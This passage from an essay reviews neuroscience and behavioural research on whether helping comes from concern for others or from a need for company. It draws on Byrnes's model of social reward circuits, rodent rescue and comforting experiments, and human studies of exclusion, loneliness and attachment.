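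3. Some predictors learn from the person's own bodily feelings, and only while the person is paying attention to them. One might learn to link the felt sense of stress with the bodily state of stress.
4. When the flag comes on, attention leaves the person's own body for a fraction of a second. Any idea of a feeling that is active at that moment probably concerns the other person. The predictor responds to it anyway, which gives the innate part of the brain a brief readout of how the other person seems to feel.
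5. A friend-or-enemy setting determines what the readout is worth. If the other person counts as a friend, their pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is unpleasant. If they count as an enemy, it is the other way round.
6. A brief rise in arousal tracks how much is at stake in dealing with this person, and it makes the reward larger or smaller.

Byrnes gives the example of Zoe, a tyrannical boss. One predictor in an employee's brain learns that seeing Zoe usually leads to stress for the employee. But the predictor that supplies the readout responds only if Zoe herself seems stressed. The brain can therefore tell "she makes me anxious" from "she is anxious", a distinction that any real concern for Zoe would require.

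A rough formula for the result is

reward = friend-or-enemy setting × stakes × the other's apparent pleasure

where the setting is negative for enemies and displeasure counts as negative pleasure. In the example of the box, the setting and the stakes together would determine the weight *w*. It would be high for a close friend and near zero for someone who hardly matters. For an enemy it would be negative, so the prisoner's distress would be a reason to keep the box shut.

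### Sympathy, approval and loneliness

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, according to whether the circuit is set to "friend" or "enemy" and whether the other person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
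| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Approval reward needs no separate mechanism. Eye contact triggers the flag especially strongly, and someone who has just met your eye is probably thinking about you. If they look pleased at that moment, they are probably pleased with you. You therefore learn to seek approval through a circuit that only tracks other people's pleasure.

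Byrnes thinks compassion and the desire for approval can vary separately even if both come from one circuit, because people differ in what sets the circuit off. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to want approval. He extends this to predict that people with generally low arousal will care more about status relative to compassion, but he says he hasn't checked this.

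By contrast, Byrnes thinks loneliness has its own circuit, as do play, love and lust, and he cites the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues. He therefore groups concern for others with the desire for approval and separates both from the desire for company, whereas Baumeister and Leary tied the desire for approval to the desire for company. If he is right, a person who never felt lonely could have a normal amount of sympathy.

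The need for company could still partly influence sympathy through the friend-or-enemy setting. Byrnes suggests that we come to see people as friends partly because good things happen around them, as when somebody feeds us when we are hungry. Somebody who relieves our loneliness should come to seem like a friend for the same reason. The need for company would then affect whom we sympathize with, but it would not be the source of our sympathy.

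Byrnes argues that a person who helps for the sake of sympathy reward is pursuing more than a pleasant feeling. The reward is a signal in the brain, but the desire is for whatever the person was thinking of just before the signal came. If the thought of a happy friend keeps bringing reward, the person comes to want the friend to be happy as an end in itself. This improves on the anchoring argument, because sympathy reward would teach Anna to value her friends' happiness and not just being agreeable.

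But sympathy reward depends on how the friend seems to be doing. Byrnes points out that people can stop the unpleasant feeling by looking away, by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter, or by persuading themselves that he is fine. Sympathy reward even gives people some reason to slip a happiness drug into an unhappy friend's drink against his wishes. Byrnes thinks approval reward helps keep people from doing these things, since they like to think of themselves as people others would admire. So even on his account, sympathy reward doesn't produce reliable kindness without other motives.

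Byrnes acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. He is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, and feels "pretty good" about the readout, but he calls his accounts of particular drives "much more new and speculative" and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know which neurons carry the flag or the friend-or-enemy setting, although his best guess for the flag is one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. He suggests searching for the flag by locating the brain's innate face detector and then studying, one group at a time, the cells that receive its signals.

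Rodents may have a version of the circuit, but Byrnes doesn't think their helpful behaviour proves it. A rat might help another simply because it innately likes the squeaks of a happy rat.

### Mice that comfort each other

Experiments on mice can test whether care for distressed adults relies on the same mechanisms as parental care, though they can't test the whole of Byrnes's circuit. They usually measure allogrooming, one animal grooming another. Ye Emily Wu, Weizhe Hong and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that mice comfort stressed companions this way, and traced the behaviour to the medial amygdala.

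*Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* describes a simple version of the test. The researchers removed one mouse from a pair for half an hour and either left it in an empty cage or stressed it by restraining it. They then reunited the pair for 15 minutes. The mouse that had stayed behind groomed a stressed partner more than an unstressed one, and neither sex nor familiarity made a difference.

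The need for company doesn't easily explain this, because the mice at home had all been apart from their partners for the same half-hour and should have wanted company equally. They were evidently responding to something about the stressed mouse, though that may have been only its smell or its willingness to sit still.

Mice that had lived alone since weaning did not groom stressed partners more than unstressed ones. If the need for company produced comforting from day to day, these mice should have been among the most eager to comfort. The result does fit the weaker idea that early company helps the capacity for concern develop. But long isolation also disturbs mice in many other ways, and the lack of comforting may be just another of its effects.

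Being comforted seems to matter as well. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* (2026) examined how receiving comforting touch affects a mouse's later grooming of others. Stressed mice that were comforted had more active neurons in a part of the thalamus that processes touch than stressed mice that weren't. The researchers found no significant increase in active neurons in the medial amygdala, the medial preoptic area or the anterior cingulate cortex, three regions that help control comforting behavior. Receiving comfort may therefore depend on different cells from giving it.

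Hong's laboratory has since tested the link with parenting directly. According to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*, mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults, and general sociability did not explain this. Preston would predict this result. If comforting came from a need for company, we would more naturally expect the most sociable mice to be the best comforters.

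The team found neurons in the medial preoptic area that became active when a mouse met a stressed adult. When they silenced neurons that had been active around pups, the mice comforted stressed adults less. They also identified a pathway from this area to the dopamine system that could increase or decrease both parenting and comforting. Both behaviours released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens.

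This is the best evidence so far that care for adults draws on the mechanisms of care for pups. It also suggests that care and the need for company are at least partly separate in the preoptic area, since Liu's isolation neurons did not respond to pups. But the receptor neurons that Fukumitsu and colleagues studied nearby affect both, so the separation is incomplete. To settle the question, someone would need to record how the same cells respond to isolation, a pup and a stressed adult. Dopamine can't be used to distinguish the two, because it also rose when Liu's mice were reunited.

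### Who gets the relief

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, studied mice whose cagemates were in pain. When the observers became stressed too, they groomed their cagemates and licked the injured spot in particular. A need for company alone doesn't explain why they chose the injury, since any contact would satisfy that need.

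The team traced a chain of signals behind this behaviour. The paraventricular nucleus releases vasopressin, a hormone related to oxytocin, into part of the amygdala. Neurons there then activate the ventral tegmental area, which contributes to reward. The commentary *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving* explains that inhibiting this last connection reduced caregiving, while stimulating it with light made mice groom and lick more. Mice also preferred places where they received this stimulation.

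Caregiving reduced stress in both animals, so the helper may have been relieving its own discomfort, which Batson calls personal distress. One experiment strengthens this worry. Stimulating the pathway with light lowered the stress hormone corticosterone in observers separated by a divider from a distressed cagemate, so the brain can apparently produce a helper's relief even when no help has been given.

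This shows why researchers can't infer concern from the fact that helping is rewarding. It doesn't show that the mouse wanted only relief, since a person who comforts a crying child also feels better afterwards and may have been thinking only of the child.

### Tending the unconscious

In 2025, several teams reported that mice respond more dramatically when a companion is unconscious. *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described mice that groomed an unconscious companion, bit at its mouth and pulled out its tongue. Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation* compared this to CPR. ScienceAlert reports that the mice pulled out the tongue in half of cases, and that the companions they tended could walk again well before those left alone.

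Sun, Wu and Hong reported similar behaviour in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*. Mice intensely groomed an unresponsive mouse around the face and mouth, which also sped up its recovery. Activity in the groomer's medial amygdala reflected whether the other mouse was unresponsive. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, by a different team, found that a pathway from the thalamus to the nucleus accumbens starts the behaviour.

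Hiroyuki Arakawa, a pharmacologist at the University of Michigan, doubts that the mice were trying to revive their companions. In *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* (2025), Arakawa notes that the companions in the study by Wenjian Sun, Zhang and colleagues differed in posture as well as responsiveness.

| Companion | Posture | Grooming and contact with the mouth or eyes |
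|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, from an anaesthetic | On its back | Frequent |
| Dead | On its back | Frequent |
| "Sleeping", apparently also from an anaesthetic | On its belly | Rare |
| Awake | Standing or moving | Rare |

Mice rarely lie on their backs, whether resting or meeting another mouse. Arakawa thinks this posture exposed the companion's open mouth, and that an animal that doesn't resist invites grooming. Healthy mice also investigate each other's mouths, for example to smell what another mouse has eaten. Pulling out the tongue, or removing something stuck in the mouth, could be a by-product of ordinary grooming. He adds that the video couldn't show licking, so the researchers counted time in contact with the companion's face as grooming.

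Independent evidence supports the idea that mice like to clean each other. In *Uncovering hidden prosocial behaviors underlying aggression motivation in mice and young children*, mice without a sense of smell groomed intruders more when the intruders were smeared with glue, and concentrated on the sticky side. The groomers didn't prefer glue when offered a choice, so they probably weren't after the glue itself. Mice also groomed paint off anaesthetised companions, which couldn't clean themselves.

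The pathway from the thalamus is some evidence against Arakawa's reading. Some of the neurons it reaches responded differently to the rescue-like behaviour than to sniffing, grooming or licking the eyes, so the brain seems to process it differently from ordinary grooming. This does not show that the animal wants to revive its companion, because the difference could come from the movement involved in pulling a tongue. The activity in the medial amygdala would be stronger evidence if it appeared whenever a companion was unconscious, whatever its posture.

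Arakawa's least convincing argument is that if tongue-pulling shows a wish to rescue, then cannibalism in mice must show a wish to murder. Mice might have one of these motives without the other, so each claim needs its own evidence. His point about posture is much stronger and fairly easy to test. Researchers could lay unconscious mice on their bellies and find a way to present responsive ones on their backs. If mice still tended the unconscious ones more, posture wouldn't explain the difference.

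Curiosity is another possible explanation. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool* (2019) concluded that mice that seemed to rescue restrained companions were interested in the device itself. Curiosity might also explain why mice tend unconscious companions, since an unconscious body is an unusual object. However, the experiments with unconscious mice found more tending between familiar mice, which curiosity would not obviously predict.

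Even if the mice were trying to wake their companions, they might have done so because they wanted company, which an unconscious mouse can't provide much of. Comforting a stressed mouse also involves plenty of contact. In the worked example, opening the box leaves the helper with less company. Helping didn't have that effect in any of these experiments, so they can't show how much a mouse would give up for another's relief.

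## Do rats free a trapped companion to help it or to have company?

When a rat frees a trapped companion, it usually helps the companion and gains its company at the same time. But researchers can arrange for the freed rat to end up away from the one that opened the trap. If rats still learn to open it then, company can't be their only reason.

### The tube and the second exit

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason published the best-known of these experiments in *Science* in 2011, and Science in the Classroom reprints it with notes as *Rats to the rescue!* They housed rats in pairs for two weeks, then locked one of each pair in a plastic tube in the middle of an arena and let the other move around freely. The trapped rat had room to turn round, and the two could hear, smell and touch each other through holes. The free rat could release its cagemate by tipping over the door, which took some force.

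Rats that learned to free a trapped companion took about a week. After 12 days of testing, 23 of the 30 rats were opening the door within minutes, compared with 5 of 40 controls. Of the controls, 20 had an empty tube and eight had a tube with a toy rat inside. The other 12 had an empty tube and a cagemate moving freely behind a perforated divider, so having another rat nearby was evidently not enough to make them open doors.

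Another group could open two tubes, one holding the cagemate and one holding five chocolate chips. From the sixth day on, they opened both about equally quickly. On average, they ate 3.5 chips and left 1.5 for the cagemate, while rats given the chocolate and an empty tube ate 4.8.

To test whether the rats wanted company, the team gave the tube a different exit that led into a separate arena. Twelve rats first spent 12 days with the ordinary tube, and the nine that were still opening it moved on to the new one. The new tube held a cagemate for about four weeks and was empty for another four, in an order that varied between rats. The rats opened the tube when it held a cagemate, although they couldn't join the cagemate afterwards, and stopped opening it when it was empty.

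Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason concluded that rats will free a companion without expecting contact. They were more cautious about the motive, and wrote that the rats acted to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". On that reading, the experiment doesn't show whether the rats acted out of empathic concern or personal distress.

### Why the order of training matters

In 2014, the psychologist Alan Silberberg and his colleagues gave the no-contact test to rats that had never opened the tube before. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024), which Silberberg co-wrote, reports that these rats did not keep opening it. Silva and colleagues later got the same result.

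The rats in the 2011 test had already spent 12 days learning that opening the tube brought them a companion, so they may have kept opening it out of habit. Silberberg's team found signs of such a habit. Rats that were used to touching the tube's door kept touching it even when this no longer freed anyone.

A simple habit doesn't explain why the rats in the 2011 study stopped opening the empty tube. Four of the nine were given the empty tube first, stopped opening it, and started again when it held a cagemate. But opening the door had only been rewarding when a cagemate was trapped inside, so the sight and smell of a trapped cagemate could have triggered the habit. Silva's team observed an even more persistent habit in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020). After a series of trials with a trapped rat, their rats kept opening the box when it was empty.

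Silberberg's result also has a weakness, because a rat beside the tube already has some company through the holes and loses it if its companion leaves by the distant exit. Like the animal in the box, the rat could care about its companion and still leave the door shut. The untrained rats' failure to open the door suggests that any concern they felt did not outweigh this loss, but they may still have felt some.

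### Soaked rats and calmed rats

In a 2015 study by Sato and colleagues, rats opened a door to let a cagemate stuck in a pool of water climb into their dry compartment, but they seldom opened it when the cagemate was dry. A rat that only wants company should let in a dry cagemate as readily as a wet, distressed one. *Why help others?*, a 2023 review, reports that voles also opened a door for soaked partners but not for dry ones.

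Critics replied that Sato's team had tested the dry rats in a different apparatus and hadn't shown that rats would free a wet one from it. Or the helpers may already have had enough company. Under the formula for a homeostatic drive, a rat near its set point has little reason to let in a companion, so shutting out a dry rat doesn't prove that company never matters. But this can't explain the more important result, that the same rats opened the door for a wet one.

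Ben-Ami Bartal's group instead changed the helper's state by giving rats an anxiety-reducing drug (*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, 2016). The drugged rats still opened a tube to get chocolate, so they were evidently not too sleepy or clumsy to work the door, but they did not open one to free a cagemate. The group argued that rats help only when they can respond emotionally to the other's distress, and that the wish for company can't be the motive.

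There is reasonable evidence that rats free a companion in reaction to distress, but the anxiety-reducing drug might also have dulled their wish for company. In mice, that wish seems to be partly a wish to end an unpleasant state, the kind of state such a drug would relieve. And if calming the helper removes its reason to help, the helper may have been trying to calm itself.

*Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that rats freed strangers of their own strain just as they freed cagemates, but did not free strangers of another strain. After sharing a cage with just one rat of the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. Both views can explain the result, since familiarity might make a rat's distress more moving or its company more attractive.

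### Contact without rescue, and rescue without contact

If rats free a trapped companion to have company, they should also work for company when no rat needs rescuing. In *Does a rat free a trapped rat due to empathy* (2018), Hachiga and colleagues let six rats choose between two compartments in a maze. Entering one released a rat from a tube, and the other was empty. The rats preferred the compartment with the trapped rat, which would be expected whether they wanted to help or to have company. In a second condition, each compartment held a rat. Nugroho and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2018 study, interpret its results as favouring a social motive. They also cite Heslin and Brown, who reported in 2021 that rats showed no preference for helping when they could get social contact at the same time.

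In *Social preference in rats* (2021), Hackenberg, Vanderhooft and colleagues replaced the tube with a loose harness that kept the companion in its own chamber. A rat pressed one of two levers to open a door, then had 45 seconds with whatever was behind it. In the first experiment, three rats chose a cagemate over an empty chamber about 62% of the time, and a stranger over the cagemate about 72% of the time. The attraction of a cagemate was modest, and one rat slightly preferred chewing an empty harness. In a later experiment, rats pressed more when they lived alone than when they lived in pairs, which fits the idea of a social need.

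Hackenberg's laboratory had already measured how hard rats will work to release a cagemate. Vanderhooft and colleagues raised the number of lever presses needed for a release and recorded how often rats still released the cagemate. An equation that describes demand for food, water and drugs accounted for 96% of the variation. Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, argue that a desire for contact predicts this pattern, while empathy gives no clear prediction about the effect of effort. That seems unfair to the empathy explanation, since people who care about others also help less when helping is harder. The demand curves show that rats value a release but not what they value about it.

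Wan's team also re-examined the 2011 finding that rats share chocolate, this time using sugar pellets. Three rats could press one lever for food and another to release a cagemate for 30 seconds. When they had plenty to eat in their home cages, they chose the two about equally often, much as in 2011. When food was short, they chose food up to 92% of the time. They shared only about 1% of the food they earned. Wan and colleagues suspect that the rats in the 2011 study left some chocolate chips because they were full, but rats in that study with no companion to free ate nearly all of theirs. A simpler explanation is that the freed cagemate got to some of the chips first.

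Cox and Reichel (2019), in *Rats display empathic behavior independent of the opportunity for social interaction*, took the opposite approach to Hackenberg's. They kept the distressed partner but removed the chance of contact after the rescue, and rats still helped. Their result may differ from Silberberg's because their partners were in water, while Silberberg's were in a dry tube. If being soaked is much worse than being in a tube, a rat could care enough to rescue a partner from water but not from a tube.

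*The bystander effect in rats* (2020) found that rats helped a trapped rat less when the arena also held another rat that a drug had made unable to help. A wish for company could explain this, because the helper already had a free companion. But rats helped more when the other rats were able to help, even though those rats were company too.

### Is the tube unpleasant?

A rat can't be relieving its cagemate's distress if the cagemate is comfortable. In 2011, the team heard alarm calls in 13% of recordings with a trapped rat, compared with 3–5% in the control conditions. The calls were most common in the first three days, before many rats had learned to open the door. They may have become less common because the trapped rats grew used to the tube or because their cagemates freed them sooner.

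Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, first taught rats to open the tube for food, so that they wouldn't have to discover the method by accident. When a cagemate was inside, 12 of 14 rats opened the door on the first trial. They opened it faster for a cagemate than when the tube was empty, and fastest for food, though their food was restricted during the food trials.

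The laboratory later used the videos from this experiment to test whether the tube was unpleasant. Blystad, Asare and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Release Paradigm*, reasoned that a rat that had disliked being locked in the tube should avoid it. In the five minutes after release, the freed rats went back into the tube as often as their helpers did. The pairs also made more of the high-pitched calls associated with pleasant states before the release than after. But the researchers couldn't tell which rat was calling, and background noise made the recordings of distress calls unusable.

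Nugroho and colleagues locked eight rats in a tube for up to 20 minutes at a time in four or five sessions, then left it open. The rats spent about 18% of the next session inside. Rats that had never been locked in spent about 38%, and chance would give 6.6%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only eight rats in each group it could easily be real. The difference was clearer in dwarf hamsters. In 120 photographs of each animal, hamsters that had been locked in appeared in the tube 8 times on average, and the others 44 times. Nugroho's team suggests that the animals that had been locked in were bored with the tube.

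All these tests measure whether rodents like an open tube, which resembles a burrow. A person can like their bedroom and still hate being locked in it. The results are evidence against the tube causing severe or lasting distress, but they don't rule out that rats would prefer to be let out.

When a trap is clearly distressing, rats may not help. Kalamari and colleagues, whom Nugroho's team quotes, first used a cylinder so narrow that the trapped rat struggled and couldn't turn round. The free rats kept away from it and never pressed the lever that would have opened it. This looks like personal distress in Batson's sense. Rats don't always avoid a suffering companion, though, because they did help soaked partners.

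### Contact and escape varied separately

Han, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the motives more directly in *An Empirical Study on the Motivations for Helping Behavior in Rodents*, using 108 male rats and an apparatus with three chambers. A free rat in the middle chamber could release another rat from a small box in the next chamber by touching a sensor five times, which it had learned to do for chocolate. The researchers controlled whether the free rat could then join the released rat, and whether it could retreat to a dark chamber on the other side.

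Without the dark room, rats that could join their companion kept opening the box quickly. Rats that couldn't join it took longer from session to session, and eventually failed to open the box within the 15 minutes allowed. When there was a dark room, the rats without contact kept opening the box, while those with contact became slower. In a third experiment, having been in the box themselves did not make rats more helpful. But earlier experience of contact in the apparatus made rats keep helping when they couldn't join their companion. This supports Silberberg's suspicion that what rats have learned about contact affects how they behave when it is no longer possible.

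Han and colleagues conclude that the rats mainly want contact and an interesting environment, and that relief from personal distress helps to sustain the behaviour. The rats kept opening the box even when they could go to the dark room instead. By Batson's reasoning, this could be a sign of concern, because a rat that wanted only to end its own distress could have gone there and left the box shut. But rats are nocturnal and bright light makes them anxious, so the dark room may just have made the whole apparatus more bearable, and a calmer rat may be more willing to press a sensor.

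The table leaves out differences in training, except where they seem to have changed the result.

| Experiment | Partner's situation | Contact after release? | Did rats keep releasing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Ami Bartal's team, 2011 | Locked in a tube | Yes | Yes, 23 of 30 |
| The same, with a separate exit | Locked in a tube | No, but the helpers had earlier had contact | Yes, nine trained rats |
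| Silberberg's team, 2014 | Locked in a tube | No, and the helpers were untrained | No |
| Sato's team, 2015 | In water | Yes | Yes |
| Sato's team, 2015 | Dry | Yes | Seldom |
| Cox and Reichel | In water | No | Yes |
| Hackenberg and colleagues | In a loose harness, not a tube | Yes | Yes, they kept pressing for access |
| Han and colleagues, no dark room | Locked in a box | Yes | Yes |
| The same | Locked in a box | No | No |
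| The same, with a dark room | Locked in a box | No | Yes |

If rats act only for company, they should release a partner whenever this brings contact, whatever state the partner is in. If they act only out of concern, they should release a distressed partner even when this brings no contact, and they have no reason to release a comfortable one. The tube experiments mostly fit the company explanation, and the water experiments mostly fit concern. The most likely explanation is that rats both want company and react in some way to another's distress, and that being trapped in the tube is too mild to cause much of that reaction.

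Silberberg's team argued that the desire for company is the better explanation because it is simpler. That is true only if it also explains the results with soaked rats, which it does only if the objections to those experiments are correct. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* (2020) calls the wish for contact an unlikely explanation, partly because rats free partners even when contact is impossible, but this overlooks how much that result depends on training. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026) still asks whether a selfish desire for contact could explain this kind of helping.

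### An experiment that would decide

Nobody seems likely to settle the matter with another tube and another exit. A better experiment would vary the helper's need for company and the partner's distress independently, and the formula for a homeostatic drive shows what to look for. Let *s* be the helper's set point, *h* its current level of contact, *c* the contact that a release adds, *D* the partner's distress and *w* the weight the helper gives to ending it. Then

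value of releasing = (*s* − *h*)² − (*s* − *h* − *c*)² + *wD* = 2*c*(*s* − *h*) − *c*² + *wD*

Isolation lowers *h*, which raises the value of a release only if *c* is above zero. The partner's distress raises the value only if *w* is above zero, with or without contact. Suppose *s* is 10, *h* is 8 for a group-living helper and 4 for an isolated one, a release adds either 2 units of contact or none, and being soaked counts as 25 units of distress. With *w* at 0.5, the values are as follows.

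| Partner | Contact after release? | Helper from a group | Isolated helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Yes | 4 | 20 |
| Soaked | Yes | 16.5 | 32.5 |
| Dry | No | 0 | 0 |
| Soaked | No | 12.5 | 12.5 |

If rats want only company, *w* is zero and soaking the partner should make no difference in any row, whereas isolating the helper should make no difference if rats act only out of concern.

Researchers already have most of the methods they would need. In *Short-Term Isolation Increases Social Interactions of Male Rats*, Niesink and Van Ree (1982) found that a short time alone makes rats more sociable. Keeping it short would also avoid the wider damage that long isolation does. *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* (2023) describes a trap with a funnel of ice above it that drips cold water on the rat inside. Using the same trap without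 the ice for a dry partner would avoid the objection to Sato's two sets of apparatus. The helpers could learn to open the door for food, as Blystad's rats did, so that they wouldn't learn to expect company from opening it.

Even if soaking the partner had an effect, the helper might be acting to relieve its own discomfort. To test this, half the helpers would need an exit to a place where they couldn't see, hear or smell the partner, but which was otherwise no more attractive than the arena. A rat that wanted only its own relief should leave. If soaking the partner made rats open the trap just as quickly when they could leave as when they couldn't, concern would be the better explanation.

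The clearest test would make the helper lose company by helping. If the partner sits right behind a perforated wall and releasing it takes it away, *c* is −1. With the same numbers, freeing a soaked partner is worth 7.5 to a helper from a group and −0.5 to an isolated one. Rats with both motives should then free their companions less readily when they are lonely.

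## Are people who want more company kinder?

If the need for company sustains kindness from day to day, people who want more company ought to be kinder. But a person can want more company because their current level *h* has fallen or because their set point *s* was high to begin with. Either can widen the gap between *s* and *h* in the formula for a homeostatic drive. Suppose Maria has a set point of 10 and a level of 8, while Joan has a set point of 6 and a level of 2. Joan's drive is 16 and Maria's is 4, so Joan is lonelier today, although Maria needs more company to be content.

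Making people feel left out in an experiment lowers *h*, and surveys of loneliness measure the gap. Both methods can show whether people are kinder when they are short of company. That is a separate question from whether people like Maria are kinder than people like Joan, which is harder to study because nobody has a good way to measure the set point.

### After a rejection

In 2007, two groups of psychologists published results that seem to conflict. Jean Twenge and colleagues found that exclusion made people less helpful. Jon Maner and colleagues reported in *Does social exclusion motivate interpersonal reconnection?* that the threat of exclusion made people want more company. Across six experiments, their participants became more interested in making friends and working with others, formed better impressions of strangers, and gave larger rewards to new partners.

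Twenge's result seems more typical. *Testing effects of social rejection on aggressive and prosocial behavior* (Quarmley, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) pooled published and unpublished experiments with 3,864 participants. Rejection reduced helpful behaviour by 0.59 standard deviations across seven studies. If helpfulness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen rejected person would be less helpful than a randomly chosen accepted one about two times in three. Rejection also increased aggression, by 0.41 standard deviations across 19 studies. The effect was 0.71 in 15 studies that let people be either aggressive or nice, so people weren't aggressive merely for lack of a chance to be nice.

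Exclusion did not always make people warmer in Maner's experiments. Excluded people did not warm to those who had excluded them, or to new partners they didn't expect to meet face to face. Those who were especially afraid of being judged badly did not warm to new partners either. The extra generosity therefore appeared mainly when it might win a companion, which makes it look self-interested, like the shopkeeper's honesty with his customers. This isn't conclusive, because people may also care more about someone they are about to meet.

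The generosity needn't be calculated, either. *Intrapersonal and interpersonal processes of social exclusion*, a review, notes that excluded people respond to even a remote chance of connection. For example, they mimic strangers' smiles in photographs, even though doing so can't win them a friend.

The effect of exclusion on helping can depend on how people see their situation. *The influence of social exclusion on prosocial behavior of college students* describes an experiment in which researchers excluded or included students and primed them to think either about possible gains or about avoiding losses. Among students primed to think about losses, the average score for helpful behaviour was 1.96 after exclusion and 3.88 after inclusion. Among those primed to think about gains, the scores were 3.54 and 4.00. Exclusion may therefore reduce helping largely by making people guarded. If so,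 they might still care about others but act on that concern less.

The kind of exclusion can matter too. PsyPost's *When do consumers react to social exclusion with charitable behavior?* summarises four experiments in which people recalled being left out or experienced it online. Being ignored made them prefer clothes with conspicuous brand logos but did not change their willingness to donate or volunteer. This looks more like a drive for approval than concern for others.

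All these experiments have the same weakness as tests of the anchoring claim. Rejection is an insult as well as a loss of company, so people may help less because they are hurt or angry. The ten-hour isolation study created a need for company without insulting anyone, but it measured craving rather than helping. Letting participants donate anonymously after the isolation would be a much fairer test.

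Some of the early exclusion experiments were also small. One well-known study, with 32 participants, reported that excluded people were better at telling real smiles from fake ones, a skill that should help people find friends. In *Does Social Exclusion Improve Detection of Real and Fake Smiles?* (2021), Schindler and Trede repeated the study with 201 participants. Excluded people did better than a control group but not significantly better than included people, and the effect was much smaller than in the original.

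### When loneliness lasts

A person who has been lonely for years may have stopped expecting much from other people. Cacioppo's theory allows for this, because it holds that loneliness pushes people towards others but also makes them look after themselves first, so it doesn't clearly predict whether lonely people will be more or less helpful.

People who want more company are, on average, slightly less helpful. *Is loneliness linked to prosociality?*, a meta-analysis by Malon, Gajos and Okruszek of 32 studies with 42,353 participants, found a correlation of −0.109 between loneliness and helpful behaviour or attitudes. A version they presented at a 2023 conference, *Lonely and Selfish?*, included 36 studies and found a correlation of −0.118. Loneliness accounts for only about 1% of the variation in helpfulness. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 47 of every 100 people in the lonelier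 half are also in the more helpful half, compared with 50 if there were no relationship.

The link was somewhat stronger for helping in emergencies (−0.202) and for responding to requests (−0.141), but those figures come from only three studies. Malon's team also found few studies that observed how lonely adults behave, and much of the evidence is therefore self-reported.

*Positive attitudes and negative expectations in lonely individuals* found that lonelier people thought others less fair and less trustworthy, yet said they were slightly more willing to help. All the effects were small. The largest, on beliefs about fairness, was −0.11 on a standardised scale, and the one for willingness to help was 0.06. Distrust and goodwill can apparently exist in the same person, though it is easier to express goodwill in a survey than to act on it.

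An audience may also affect whether lonely people help. Huang, Liu and Liu (2016), in *Does Loneliness Necessarily Lead to a Decrease in Prosocial Behavior?*, surveyed 305 Chinese adults. Lonelier people reported less of every kind of helping except helping in public. In an experiment with another 177 adults, loneliness increased willingness to help only among women in public situations. If loneliness increased concern for others, there is no obvious reason it would do so only in public. The pattern makes more sense if some lonely people help to be noticed or liked.

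None of this shows that loneliness makes people less kind, because helpful people may have more friends. *Loneliness and the Big Five Personality Traits*, a meta-analysis with 93,668 participants, found that lonelier people tended to be less agreeable, meaning less warm and cooperative (a correlation of −0.243). Helping can also relieve loneliness. Chee et al. (2025), in *Prosociality as a means to buffer loneliness and strengthen well-being*, cite experiments in which encouraging people to do kind things immediately made them less lonely.

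Following the same people over time gives some idea of whether loneliness or self-centredness comes first. Live Science's *Lonely?* describes a study that surveyed about 230 Chicago-area adults every year from 2002 to 2013. People who were lonelier in one year tended to be more self-centred the next, even after the researchers allowed for depression and other factors. Koppes (2017), in *Loneliness can make us more self-centred*, adds that self-centredness also predicted later loneliness, but less strongly. This fits Cacioppo's idea that lonely people turn to self-protection, and goes against the idea that an unmet need for company keeps people kind. But self-centred people aren't always unkind, and something the researchers didn't measure, such as poor health, could have affected both loneliness and self-centredness.

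Being short of company, whether briefly or for a long time, doesn't generally make people kinder, although it can make them nicer to someone who might become a friend. This is evidence against the version of the anchoring claim in which the need for company has to be active to keep people kind.

### Feeling secure

A defender of the anchor could say that people become kind when others reliably meet their need for company, and that an unmet need only makes them anxious. Bowlby's attachment theory supports something like this. Securely attached people expect others to be there when needed, anxiously attached people worry that others won't be, and avoidant people try not to depend on others.

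*Attachment, caregiving, and altruism* (Mikulincer, Shaver and colleagues, 2005) tested whether a momentary feeling of security makes people more compassionate. According to Florida Tech's *Attachment, Security & Compassionate Helping*, the team ran five experiments in Israel and the United States. Participants first identified people who gave them comfort and safety. The researchers later showed them those people's names, then gave them a chance to respond to someone's distress. Seeing the names increased compassion and willingness to help, while attachment anxiety and avoidance interfered with both.

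Later work partly supports the result. In *Influences on Care for Others*, Cassidy et al. (2017) found that reminders of security made people less inclined to avoid caring for others in one study and less anxious about caring for them in another. *Can a One-Time Subtle Attachment Security Priming Impact Outcomes* tested whether posters with security cues made passers-by more helpful. The posters had an effect in a sample of about 21,000, but helping meant agreeing to take part in a study, which is very different from comforting someone in distress.

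Attachment also seems to influence why people help. Gillath, Shaver and colleagues found in *Attachment, caregiving, and volunteering* that avoidant people volunteered less, while anxious people tended to volunteer for self-enhancement. Anxiously attached people are unusually preoccupied with keeping others close, so if wanting company turned into concern for others, they should be among the most unselfish volunteers.

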